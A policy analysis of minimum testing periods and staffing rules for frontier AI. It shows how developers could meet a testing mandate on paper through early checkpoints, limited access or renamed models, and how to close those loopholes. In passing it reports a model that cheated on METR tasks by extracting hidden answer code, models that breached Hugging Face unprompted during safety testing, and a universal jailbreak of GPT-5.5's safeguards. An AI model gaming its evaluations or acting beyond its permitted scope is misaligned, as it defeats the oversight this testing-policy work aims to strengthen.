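# Loopholes in minimum testing periods and staffing requirements for AI, and how to close them

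## Testing periods and staffing requirements now in force or proposed

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually test each new one for dangerous abilities before they release it. For example, they check whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The company itself mostly decides how long to test and how many people to assign. Some officials, researchers and company heads want to replace that discretion with a testing mandate, a rule that a developer must test a model before releasing or using it. A mandate can include a testing period, which is the minimum number of days it requires before release. It can also include a staffing floor, which is the minimum number of people or working hours that must go into testing, or a budget floor, which is the minimum amount of money or computing power.

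Very few numerical minimums for testing time or staffing exist, and neither of the two best-known figures is a binding minimum. The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, gives 20 business days as an example. A US executive order of June 2026 gives 30 days as a maximum, and companies can choose not to join the scheme. In most cases, a developer that gives outside testers a week today breaks no rule.

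### How a model gets from training to release

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first and largest training run, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts the text better. Engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during the run. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Post-training can change both what a model is able to do and which requests it refuses. It also produces further checkpoints, sometimes until shortly before release, so the version that testers examine may differ from the one the public gets.

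The developer's own staff do much of the testing, and external evaluators do some of the rest. One such evaluator is METR, a US non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that do similar work. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that OpenAI invites such groups in because outside tests can check its safety claims and catch its blind spots.

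Much testing time goes into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. Testers give the model tools, try different prompts, let it use more computing power on each question, or fine-tune it for the task. If they skip this, they can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or poor testing. Software bugs and refusals to answer can also produce falsely reassuring low scores.

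Thorough elicitation is expensive. For example, to find out how much a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus, a developer can assemble specialist virology data and fine-tune the model on it before testing. According to an April 2025 *Financial Times* article, which Goldbach (2025) reposted on his blog, OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions of its models but had done so only in a limited way, on an older, less capable model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the newspaper that the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping that commitment.

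### Twenty business days in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The July 2025 Code of Practice offers providers a way to meet those duties. The relevant passage is Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models.

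Under that appendix, signatories must give their evaluation teams an appropriate amount of time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, given the risk and how new the test method is. As an example, it says that 20 business days or more will suit most risks and test methods.

In law, a bright-line rule depends on a fixed number or fact, while a standard depends on judgment. Appendix 3.4 is a standard, although it includes a number of days. A signatory that spent 12 days rerunning a familiar automated test could argue that 12 days was enough. In another case, the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees such models, could argue that 20 days was too few for a method nobody had tried before. The figure will probably still work as a default, since a company that exceeds it can easily defend its testing period, while one that falls short will have to explain why.

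The appendix gives no figures for staff or money. Signatories must provide "adequate staffing", adequate computing power (enough for long test runs, parallel runs and repeats) and adequate engineering support, partly so that someone inspects the results for bugs and refusals. The closest it comes to a measurable requirement is a list of qualifications for team members, which it offers only as indications. They might have a doctorate or equivalent research experience, have designed a recognised evaluation method, or have worked for three years in a relevant field. A signatory that hires external evaluators may rely on their own assurance that their staffing is adequate. The Code generally requires external evaluation in addition to the company's own, with exceptions that include models similar to one that has already passed assessment.

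Evaluators have arrived at a similar number. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, issued a standard called AEF-1, which states that at least 20 business days "are often necessary" for assessing "substantially novel systems" (quoted by miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*). The words "often" and "substantially" make this claim narrower than the European one. Evaluators adopt AEF-1 for themselves, and it gives them no power to make a developer wait.

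AEF-1 relies on publicity to influence developers. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard. It asks for versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, discloses in its reports how long it had access, and says publicly if it considers the access insufficient. A developer that allows only three days of access can still release on schedule, but the evaluator's report will disclose how short the access was.

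### Thirty days in the United States

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days of access to a powerful new model before they release it to other "trusted partners", who get early access to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure. A May draft proposed 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The 90-day period was also voluntary, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, but industry representatives objected that such a long review would slow product releases.

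"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum. A company can give the government two days, or none, because the order doesn't require anyone to share a model. The order also expressly states that none of its terms may be read as authorising a mandatory licence or pre-clearance. A legal commentary on Mondaq says participation may prove close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. Even if that is right, the order would still set no minimum testing period.

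The order called for a voluntary framework to fill in the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House said in early August it had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose its contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed people briefed on White House meetings, gives an outline. According to that report, the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that bring a model within its scope. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who opens them. Companies were also told that they should hand over versions as close as possible to public release, rather than early ones. If the account is accurate, someone in the government recognized that 30 days with a version that differs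 too much from the released model may be of little use for testing.

The main duties in state law don't include a minimum testing period either. The leading state laws on frontier models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for Congress to build a federal law out of them. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reviews the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) and reproduces the list of duties that OpenAI wants to carry over. Developers would evaluate severe risks, publish their safety frameworks and test reports, hire an auditor every year, report incidents, secure their models against theft and protect whistleblowers. The list includes neither a minimum testing time nor a minimum staffing level. California's law gives developers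 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but it doesn't set a length for testing. The developer decides how long to test and must then describe that decision publicly.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of them yet law, which the news site Transformer (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and so no binding testing period. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Approval and inspection can both work without a set number of days, because the agency can keep asking questions until it has answers.

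### Floors, ceilings and a proposal with no number

Steven Adler made the clearest call for a true minimum in *A "minimum testing period" for frontier AI*, a post published on 16 April 2025. Its subtitle is "When rushing wins, we all lose. Safety shouldn't put you behind." Adler is concerned about competition. If one company tests for six weeks and its rival for one, the careful company reaches the market later and gains nothing by it. A minimum period that binds both companies removes the advantage of rushing.

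Adler saw something similar at OpenAI. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an episode of the podcast *Cognitive Revolution*, he described how the company decided which uses of its models to allow. If another developer permitted a use without some guardrail, that was "a meaningful consideration for us". Each company could reason that it added little risk because another was already taking the same risk, and standards could fall step by step. Adler was discussing product policies, not testing time, but the incentive is the same, and it is the best argument for applying the same minimum to every developer.

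Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also come to support outside testing of frontier models before public release. They differ considerably on how long that testing should last.

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an American standards body, funded mostly by industry and modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. At first, companies would voluntarily share their models for review "up to 30 days before release", which is also the maximum in the executive order. Later, once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The number of days would then matter much less, because a model that failed after 30 days would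 stay off the market.

OpenAI's blueprint proposes a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models by CAISI before release, within a period that Congress would set by statute. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it didn't finish in time, for example because it lacked staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that such a requirement would be weakest when the agency is most overloaded, and would prefer that a missed deadline lead to a limited extension. The objection is strong, because automatic release at the deadline means that a shortage of staff works in the developer's favour, even if the developer did nothing to cause it. A minimum testing period would at least guarantee an understaffed evaluator that much time.

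The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) sets no minimum number of days for testing. The largest developers would have to issue a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would have access to their most capable models and publish a review of the report. The evaluator's work would therefore follow the reporting cycle more than individual launches. One enforcement option is a government agency that could act if the evaluator lacked "sufficient time and/or access" to do the job properly. The agency would have to decide whether three days, or even thirty, was too short, so a developer planning a launch could not be certain in advance that it had allowed enough time.

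### How long outside testing has lasted

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but had given some testers less than a week for o3, a far more capable model that was about to come out. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. The Decoder's summary of the article, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, adds that people involved complained of less thorough tests and too few resources, and that sources attributed the rush to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

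The two-month remark is the most useful evidence in the article, but it is weak because it comes from one unnamed person and concerns a model that few people knew how to test at the time. Testers now have ready-made tests for many of the dangers that earlier testers had to find by trial and error. But newer models can do much more, and a test of whether an AI system can work alone for many hours takes more preparation than a list of questions.

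Miclchen has collected what developers and evaluators published about the length of outside testing, up to April 2026. The compilation rests on research by an AI model, which the compiler spot-checked and corrected, and it quotes the developers' system cards (the technical reports that accompany a release) and the evaluators' own reports. Some of its entries:

| Model and release date | Outside testers | Time on record |
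|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | OpenAI began recruiting about 7 months before release; length of access not stated |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months before release, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days in the system card, "three weeks" in METR's report |
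| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since then. SecureBio assessed one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release.

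The long testing periods are all at the top of the table. The rest range from a few days to three weeks, with no steady trend. The table covers only cases with a published duration, so it may not be typical. Testers also had different jobs, so METR's three weeks on o3 and the newspaper's report of "less than a week" for some testers can both be true.

A week of outside testing does not conflict with the European Code, because the Code's 20 business days are for evaluation teams in general, including the company's own. A developer's staff may have worked on a model for months before an outsider sees it. Short windows do, however, limit what outsiders can contribute. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, with release set for 5 February. It expected that the experiments it needed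 would take a significant amount of time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic had described the arrangements for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as "fairly short notice". It disclosed both facts in its system cards.

### Why a fixed number appeals, and why it invites avoidance

A fixed number of testing days would appeal to a legislator because officials can easily check it. This matters when, as Khan notes, government evaluators compete with the companies for the same few experts, and when nobody has agreed on how to measure some of the gravest risks, such as loss of control over a model. A fixed number also treats every company alike, as Adler points out. And it would give outside testers a legal right to time that they now lack, such as 20 days with each model. One interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) attributed short testing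 windows to the fact that companies grant access voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side".

Minimum days and staff govern only what goes into testing. The public needs to know what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, and a developer can spend the required days without producing much of that knowledge. Developers have a financial reason to do this, because waiting costs money. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 just 73 days after Opus 4.5. A testing period of twenty business days, or four weeks, would take up more than a third of that interval, and a company that could not train, test and prepare a launch at the same time would lose those weeks with every new model. Staff and computing power used for testing also can't be used to build the next product. These incentives don't show that any company would cheat, but a rule has to account for the possibility.

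Testing periods are usually tied to public release. This also leaves a gap even when developers follow the rules, because a period counted back from the launch date doesn't cover earlier internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can do harm while its developer is using it only internally, and urges companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use begins.

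Even when days are counted honestly, whether a schedule meets a minimum testing period depends on which days the rule counts. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR's evaluation took three weeks, or about 15 working days, and it shared preliminary results on 1 August. No rule set a testing period for that work, but the schedule would have met a minimum of 20 working days if the rule counted days of access, and fallen about a week short if it counted days of testing.

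## Meeting a testing period with an unfinished model or unused days

When a rule leaves unclear which version of the model testers must have, or what they must be able to do with it, the gaps can be much larger than the week in METR's GPT-5 schedule. Suppose a law required developers to give evaluators "access to the model for at least 20 business days before release". A developer could comply fully even if evaluators tested the released version for only a day or two.

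No developer is subject to such a law today, so the schedules described below broke no rule. They matter because a developer that only wanted to use up the required testing days could copy features that these schedules already have for ordinary reasons.

### Starting the count on an early checkpoint

Developers use one name for a model through months of training, so "the model" can mean any checkpoint with that name. The European Commission's Code of Practice also leaves room for this, because it gives 20 business days as an example without specifying what event starts the period or which checkpoint the evaluation team must have by then. A developer could hand over a checkpoint from the middle of training, log that date as the start, and keep training for four weeks.

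The AI Office could answer that developer by citing the recitals to the European Commission's Code, in which signatories accept that they must read its measures according to their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. A statute that set only a 20-day period might give a regulator nothing similar to cite.

Whatever the model learns after the handover goes untested. A checkpoint from before the main post-training may look less capable than the finished product because it uses tools badly. It may also look more dangerous because it answers requests that the finished product would refuse. Still, an early start can help testers, who need days to connect their software, write new tasks and debug them. Much of that work carries over to a later checkpoint.

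For GPT-4.5, for example, METR got access a week before the February 2025 release, but to an earlier checkpoint than the version OpenAI launched. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2025) described METR's work as quick experiments, which METR could compare with some of OpenAI's internal results. OpenAI itself ran automated tests throughout training and on early post-trained checkpoints, then a final automated sweep on the launched model. It cautioned that scores in production "may vary slightly" with system updates, the final parameters and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message).

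That final sweep is a safeguard, and a company that only wanted to wait out the testing period would have no reason to run it. But it could find only problems OpenAI had already built tests for. METR had no chance to try new tests on the finished model before launch.

### Training through the testing period

A rule can set a minimum period of access and still let the developer change the model during it. Under the Code, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, but it need not repeat parts of earlier assessments "that are still appropriate". A company could hand over a good checkpoint on day 1, keep fine-tuning, send replacements on days 10 and 16, and argue that the results from day 5 still applied. With each replacement, the testers would have to choose between finishing their tests of the old version and starting again on the new one.

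METR's log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows how quickly test results can become outdated. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that it should treat the second checkpoint as final. A day later it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. METR published the report on 19 November, according to the list of evaluations in its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

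METR collected everything in the report after the bug notice, except for some results it labels as coming from an early checkpoint. Eleven weekdays passed between first access and publication, and the main results come from the last five. Nothing suggests that anyone planned this, but a rule that counted from first access would have credited OpenAI with all 11 days.

Other testers have also worked on successive versions of a model. Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, spent several weeks on GPT-5 "across multiple checkpoints", according to the system card, as quoted by miclchen. For GPT-4o, outside testers had snapshots from different stages of training. Apollo Research had two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its real testing window was shorter than the 12 days between the first checkpoint and the launch.

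Outside testers of GPT-5.5 received different versions of the model. SecureBio had two pre-release checkpoints and ran its tests of biological knowledge on the later one. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that these checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model" and that SecureBio planned to rerun its evaluations on the deployed model. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute each received what OpenAI called "a representative launch checkpoint", along with a version trained to refuse less. Apollo also tested a representative checkpoint. OpenAI could evidently give at least some testers something close to the final model before launch.

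Developers have a good reason to keep training a model while testers work, because they can fix the faults that testers find. If a developer had to leave the model unchanged until the period ended, it would wait weeks to fix a problem it already knew how to solve.

### How far tested and released versions differ

According to The Decoder's summary of the *Financial Times* report, a former technical employee of OpenAI called it bad practice to test checkpoints in place of the finished model, while OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. Running the same tests on both and publishing the scores could settle the dispute. Developers and evaluators have published very few such comparisons, so outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word that the two are nearly identical.

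METR compared an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a later one on two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The early checkpoint attempted each project three times and the later one twice. All ten attempts failed. The result fits OpenAI's position but supports it only weakly, because two models that both fail very hard tasks may still differ on easier ones.

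The evidence on safeguards is much better, and it shows large effects. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in a SecureBio test on laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. GPT-5.4 refused 35%, and the later GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused 0.1%. Both older models scored higher than the checkpoint on the questions they answered. A tester who marked each refusal as a wrong answer would have badly underestimated what Opus 4 knows.

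The filters a developer places around a model also affect test results. OpenAI had switched them off for SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, which was the right choice for measuring knowledge. The checkpoint SecureBio tested refused harmful requests less reliably than GPT-5.4. But the GPT-5.4 figure included the effect of its filters, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave once released.

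These figures compare different models, so they don't measure how a few weeks of post-training changed any one of them. But they show that refusal training and filters, which a developer can alter late, can determine whether a test produces a usable score at all. Two versions of a model might be "nearly identical" in their knowledge of virology but differ considerably in how often they refuse to share it.

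### Access that testers cannot use

If a mandate requires only that evaluators have "access", a developer can open an account for them on day one but leave them unable to do much with it. The developer can cap requests per hour, supply only the version with every safeguard switched on, or wait until week three to send the technical documentation. Axios reported that researchers often share a single, capped connection to the model with other testers, so they soon hit the cap and can't run large evaluations before the launch.

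Tests differ in how much computing power they need. The UK AI Security Institute allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at its narrower hacking tasks, and 100 million for each attack on a simulated network. According to OpenAI, the institute saw performance still rising at both limits. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt at its software tasks and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. A cap of 10 million tokens per attempt would have changed METR's results little, but it could have hidden much of the hacking ability the institute was trying to measure.

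Lacking the right version of a model can harm a test as much as lacking a computer. SecureBio tested with the outer filters off, but the model still refused requests because OpenAI had trained it to. On most tasks in a test of protein design, the checkpoint refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining answers. CAISI avoided this problem in its hacking tests because it could switch to the version with reduced refusals whenever the launch version refused.

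The Code's text addresses much of this. Signatories must give their evaluation teams adequate computing power and, as appropriate, the model version with the fewest safeguards, the system prompt and past test results. The Code also lists rate limits among the things to adjust when drawing out a model's full abilities. But "adequate" and "as appropriate" let the signatory make the initial decision about how much to provide, and a statute that only set a minimum number of days would impose none of these duties.

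Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold things from testers. A version without safeguards is dangerous if someone steals it. Computing power is scarce in the weeks before a launch, and the documents may not exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, advises its members to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and parameters. But a tester who waits eight days for a login can't tell whether security or indifference caused the delay.

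Developers can give testers far better access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding tools. METR still could not get a firm result, because the model often cheated on its tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number robust. Testing can therefore fall short even when a developer provides nearly everything a tester asks for, so an inconclusive result doesn't by itself prove poor access.

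Testing days can also go unused because of when the period falls. In a country whose only public holidays that season are 25 December and 1 January, a period of 20 business days that opens on Monday 7 December 2026 ends on 5 January. Eight of those days fall between 21 and 31 December, when many testers will be away. Nobody has documented a developer choosing such dates to reduce testing, and a company with a January launch might well choose them just to fit its launch plan.

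### Twenty days on paper and one day of work

These methods reinforce one another. Suppose a developer starts a 20-business-day testing period by giving testers an early checkpoint on the morning of day 1. Post-training continues until the end of day 18. The testers receive the finished model on the morning of day 19, and the developer releases it on day 21.

| Business days | What the testers have | Days toward the legal count | Days with the released model |
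|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 18 | Early checkpoint and its successors | 18 | 0 |
| 19 and 20 | Finished model | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | Release | – | – |
| Total | | 20 | 2 |

Now suppose the developer supplies half the computing power that the tests need. Tests that should take one day take two, so the work the testers can complete on the finished model is:

2 days × ½ = 1 day

The developer has met the rule in full, and the released model has received one day's work, or 5% of the 20 days.

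The calculation may slightly understate how much testers can do, because halving the computing power slows the running of tests but may have less effect on a biologist reading transcripts or questioning the model by hand. It also assumes that testers start at full speed on the morning of day 19, which may overstate what they can do. If they spend half a day connecting the new version and checking that their software still works with it, they have a day and a half left, and at half power they complete three-quarters of a day's work.

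The testers didn't waste the first 18 days either. They may have built and debugged all their tests, in which case two days could be enough to rerun a set of automated questions, but not for the open-ended exploration that finds dangers nobody had thought to test for.

### One period for several models or several tests

A rule that each model must have its own 20 days doesn't necessarily stop the periods from overlapping. A developer with three models and one evaluation team could open all three periods on the same Monday. Each model would have its 20 days on the calendar, but the team could spend fewer than seven days testing each one.

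One testing period can also cover several tests. The Code's example could mean 20 days for each risk, or a single 20-day period in which a company studies biological weapons, hacking and loss of control together. The overlap does no harm if each risk has its own team, but if the same four people study all three, they have about a week for each.

Sharing often makes sense because developers sell several variants of one model, and testing each separately would largely repeat the same work. The Code lets a signatory submit a single report on several models if it can't explain its assessment of one without referring to the others. OpenAI (2026) generally treated the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model using more computing power in parallel on each question. It tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra parallel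 computing could materially change the risks or the safeguards.

Where it tested both, OpenAI published the scores, so this case allows a check on how good a substitute one variant is for another:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry knowledge | 32.3% | 39.3% |
| DNA sequence design | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| Picking out the protein that binds its target | 0.4% | 0% |

Pro scored seven points higher than GPT-5.5 on the biochemistry test, though the rise over the previous model was still far below the 30-point jump that OpenAI had set in advance as a reason to investigate further. A fourth test covered the practical know-how someone would need to create a biological threat, and the experts' benchmark was 80%. GPT-5.5 scored below it once OpenAI excluded refusals, and Pro scored just above it, at 81.7%. The gaps are modest, and OpenAI had already decided to treat both models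 as highly capable in biology. But a developer that tested only GPT-5.5 would not have known that Pro exceeded the experts' benchmark on the know-how test.

### Late changes and the restart question

Suppose the developer adds a filter, rewrites the system prompt or runs another round of fine-tuning on day 19. If the rule only requires 20 days of testing for "the model", the developer can argue that it is still the same model with a small correction. But interpreting the rule so that any change restarts the count would penalize a company for fixing a typo.

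The Code partly addresses this. A signatory must update its report to the AI Office when a change has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. Such changes can include further post-training, new tools and more computing power per question. If the signatory made the change deliberately and plans to release it, it must first complete a new full assessment. That is close to a restart, but it depends on the word "materially", and the developer is the first to judge what is material. A company could try to avoid the duty by making five small changes and judging each separately.

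The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's defences against misuse for hacking, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got the model to answer every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. The institute could not verify whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration issue. OpenAI reported that the final launch configuration blocked all the serious jailbreaks that its other outside testers had found and verified.

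OpenAI responded to the finding as a developer should, and it disclosed the failed check. But the group that broke the safeguards never confirmed the repair, and a rule that ignored late changes would not require OpenAI to give the group more time. A full restart would have made OpenAI wait another four weeks for a check that might take days, since the attack took hours to build.

A restart rule that applied equally to unreleased models and to repairs of models already on sale would do the most harm where the repair is most urgent. If a restart delays an unreleased model, the public goes on using older ones, but if it delays a repair, people stay exposed to the fault until the new testing period ends.

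### Testing during training, and the cost of a freeze

Many evaluators would object, with good reason, to closing these loopholes by requiring developers to freeze the model on day 1. In Axios's report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research extends METR's worry about harm before release, saying that a capable model with bad aims "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". The same article describes how OpenAI's models, acting on their own in the middle of safety testing, breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A testing period that began only once the model was final would have started too late to prevent that.

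Early testing also leaves more room to act. A developer that finds a dangerous ability halfway through training can change the training data, whereas in launch week it may be able to do little more than add a filter. The METR section of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 system card says that tests on a fully trained model support only limited assurances about safety, and that testing during development may be important for stronger assurances. The Code already requires lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, though these need not meet the standards of the full evaluation. A mandate that gave no credit for testing before the final checkpoint would discourage early testing, or at least give developers no reason to involve outsiders in it.

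The Frontier Model Forum says that an outsider who wants to replicate a developer's results may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, which is often hard to achieve. It would let developers bring in outside testers at the times "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing to the party with a financial interest in it. Yet the Forum also considers open-ended testing most valuable on representative models that are about to launch or already in use, because the findings then reflect real abilities and not "development artifacts". Its members therefore accept the main reason for testing a nearly final version.

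A freeze need not stop research, because the developer can set one copy of the model aside for testing and keep training another. But the developer loses sales while the finished copy waits, and can't improve that copy, even to make it safer, without again raising the question of whether the testing period must restart.

The waiting time also depends on how much of the work needs the final model. Suppose testers in the 20-day example need eight days to design their tests, four to debug them, five to run them and three to analyse the results. They could spend the first 12 days working on an early checkpoint, but would need the finished model, with full computing power, for the remaining eight. The developer would then have to finish post-training by the end of day 12 instead of day 18.

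## Avoiding a testing period by renaming the model or its release

A deadline for finishing post-training, such as the end of day 12 in the last example, matters only if the law treats the finished checkpoint as a new model and the launch as a release. If a mandate covers "new models", a developer could avoid starting a testing period by presenting its next checkpoint as an update to the old one. If testing has to finish before "release", the developer could launch a "preview", and millions of people could use the model before the testing period ends.

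Companies choose model names largely for marketing, and version numbers don't reliably show how much a model has changed. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes the model as "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series" and also as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. A lawyer could cite the card to argue either that the model was new or that it was a revision of an old one.

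### When a changed model becomes a new one

A developer can make a stronger or cheaper model from one that testers have already assessed. It can fine-tune the old model, enlarge it by adding parameters and training it further, or distil it by training a smaller model to imitate its outputs. The developer could then sell the new model as version 5.1 and say that the testing period for version 5.0 covered it.

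The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model from its large first training run, whatever the developer does to it after that, before or after launch. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will use this definition when it enforces the AI Act. According to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the draft would have allowed a developer's own modifications, including fine-tuning, to create a new model.

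A broad definition of "model", which counts everything built from one large training run as the same model, stops a developer from escaping its duties by renaming a model. But it would work badly with a fixed testing period. The AI Act defines "placing on the market" as the *first* time a developer makes a model available in the EU. A legislator who used both definitions and required 20 business days of testing before a model is placed on the market would therefore require only one testing period per large training run, however much reinforcement learning the developer added over the next two years.

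Europe mostly avoids this problem because developers' duties continue after the first release. The Commission expects developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, and more thoroughly before key decisions. Measure 7.6 of the Code, which covers deliberate material changes, also applies whether or not the developer calls the change an update.

The Code also limits a developer's freedom to decide which changes are material. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. If the developer wrote that the case depended on the model scoring below 60% on a certain hacking test, and version 5.1 scores 63%, it will struggle to call the change immaterial.

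The Commission applies a different test to companies that modify someone else's model. Its indicative rule makes such a company responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 2 × 10^25. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach this level today. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that fine-tuning had already changed a model's abilities materially with far less computing power. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a computing threshold with a review of the risks that a change could introduce or increase.

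A developer can't use the one-third rule by hiring a contractor to do its post-training, because work done on its behalf counts as its own. A partner with its own commercial reasons for modifying the model is a harder case, and the Commission suggests that control of the parameters may be an important factor.

### The European test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

The Code also lets a developer do less testing if a new model resembles a reference model, one already assessed or otherwise accepted as safe. Appendix 2 of the European Commission's safety chapter sets out the conditions. The developer applies them to each risk separately, so a model could qualify for less testing for hacking risks but not for biological weapons risks.

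1. The developer chooses a reference model. Either that model was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the model well, which the Code assumes for its own models, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.
2. It checks whether the new model could cause harm in any materially different way. If it can reasonably foresee one, the new model fails.
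3. It compares the two models on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The new model's scores must *all* be equal or lower, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially increase the risk.
4. It looks for known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and for any other reason to believe that the risk has grown.

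If a model passes for a given risk, the developer does not need external evaluators for that risk before release and does not have to give independent evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If it passes for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. The developer must still run its own evaluations and report to the AI Office, so the Code's example of 20 business days still applies to its own team, but external evaluators lose their testing time.

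For most models that qualify, the exemption is a sensible way to save work. A flagship that clearly beats its predecessor on the benchmarks should fail the third condition, so the exemption mainly helps cheaper variants and small updates. Its weakest part is the treatment of older models. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds for concern.

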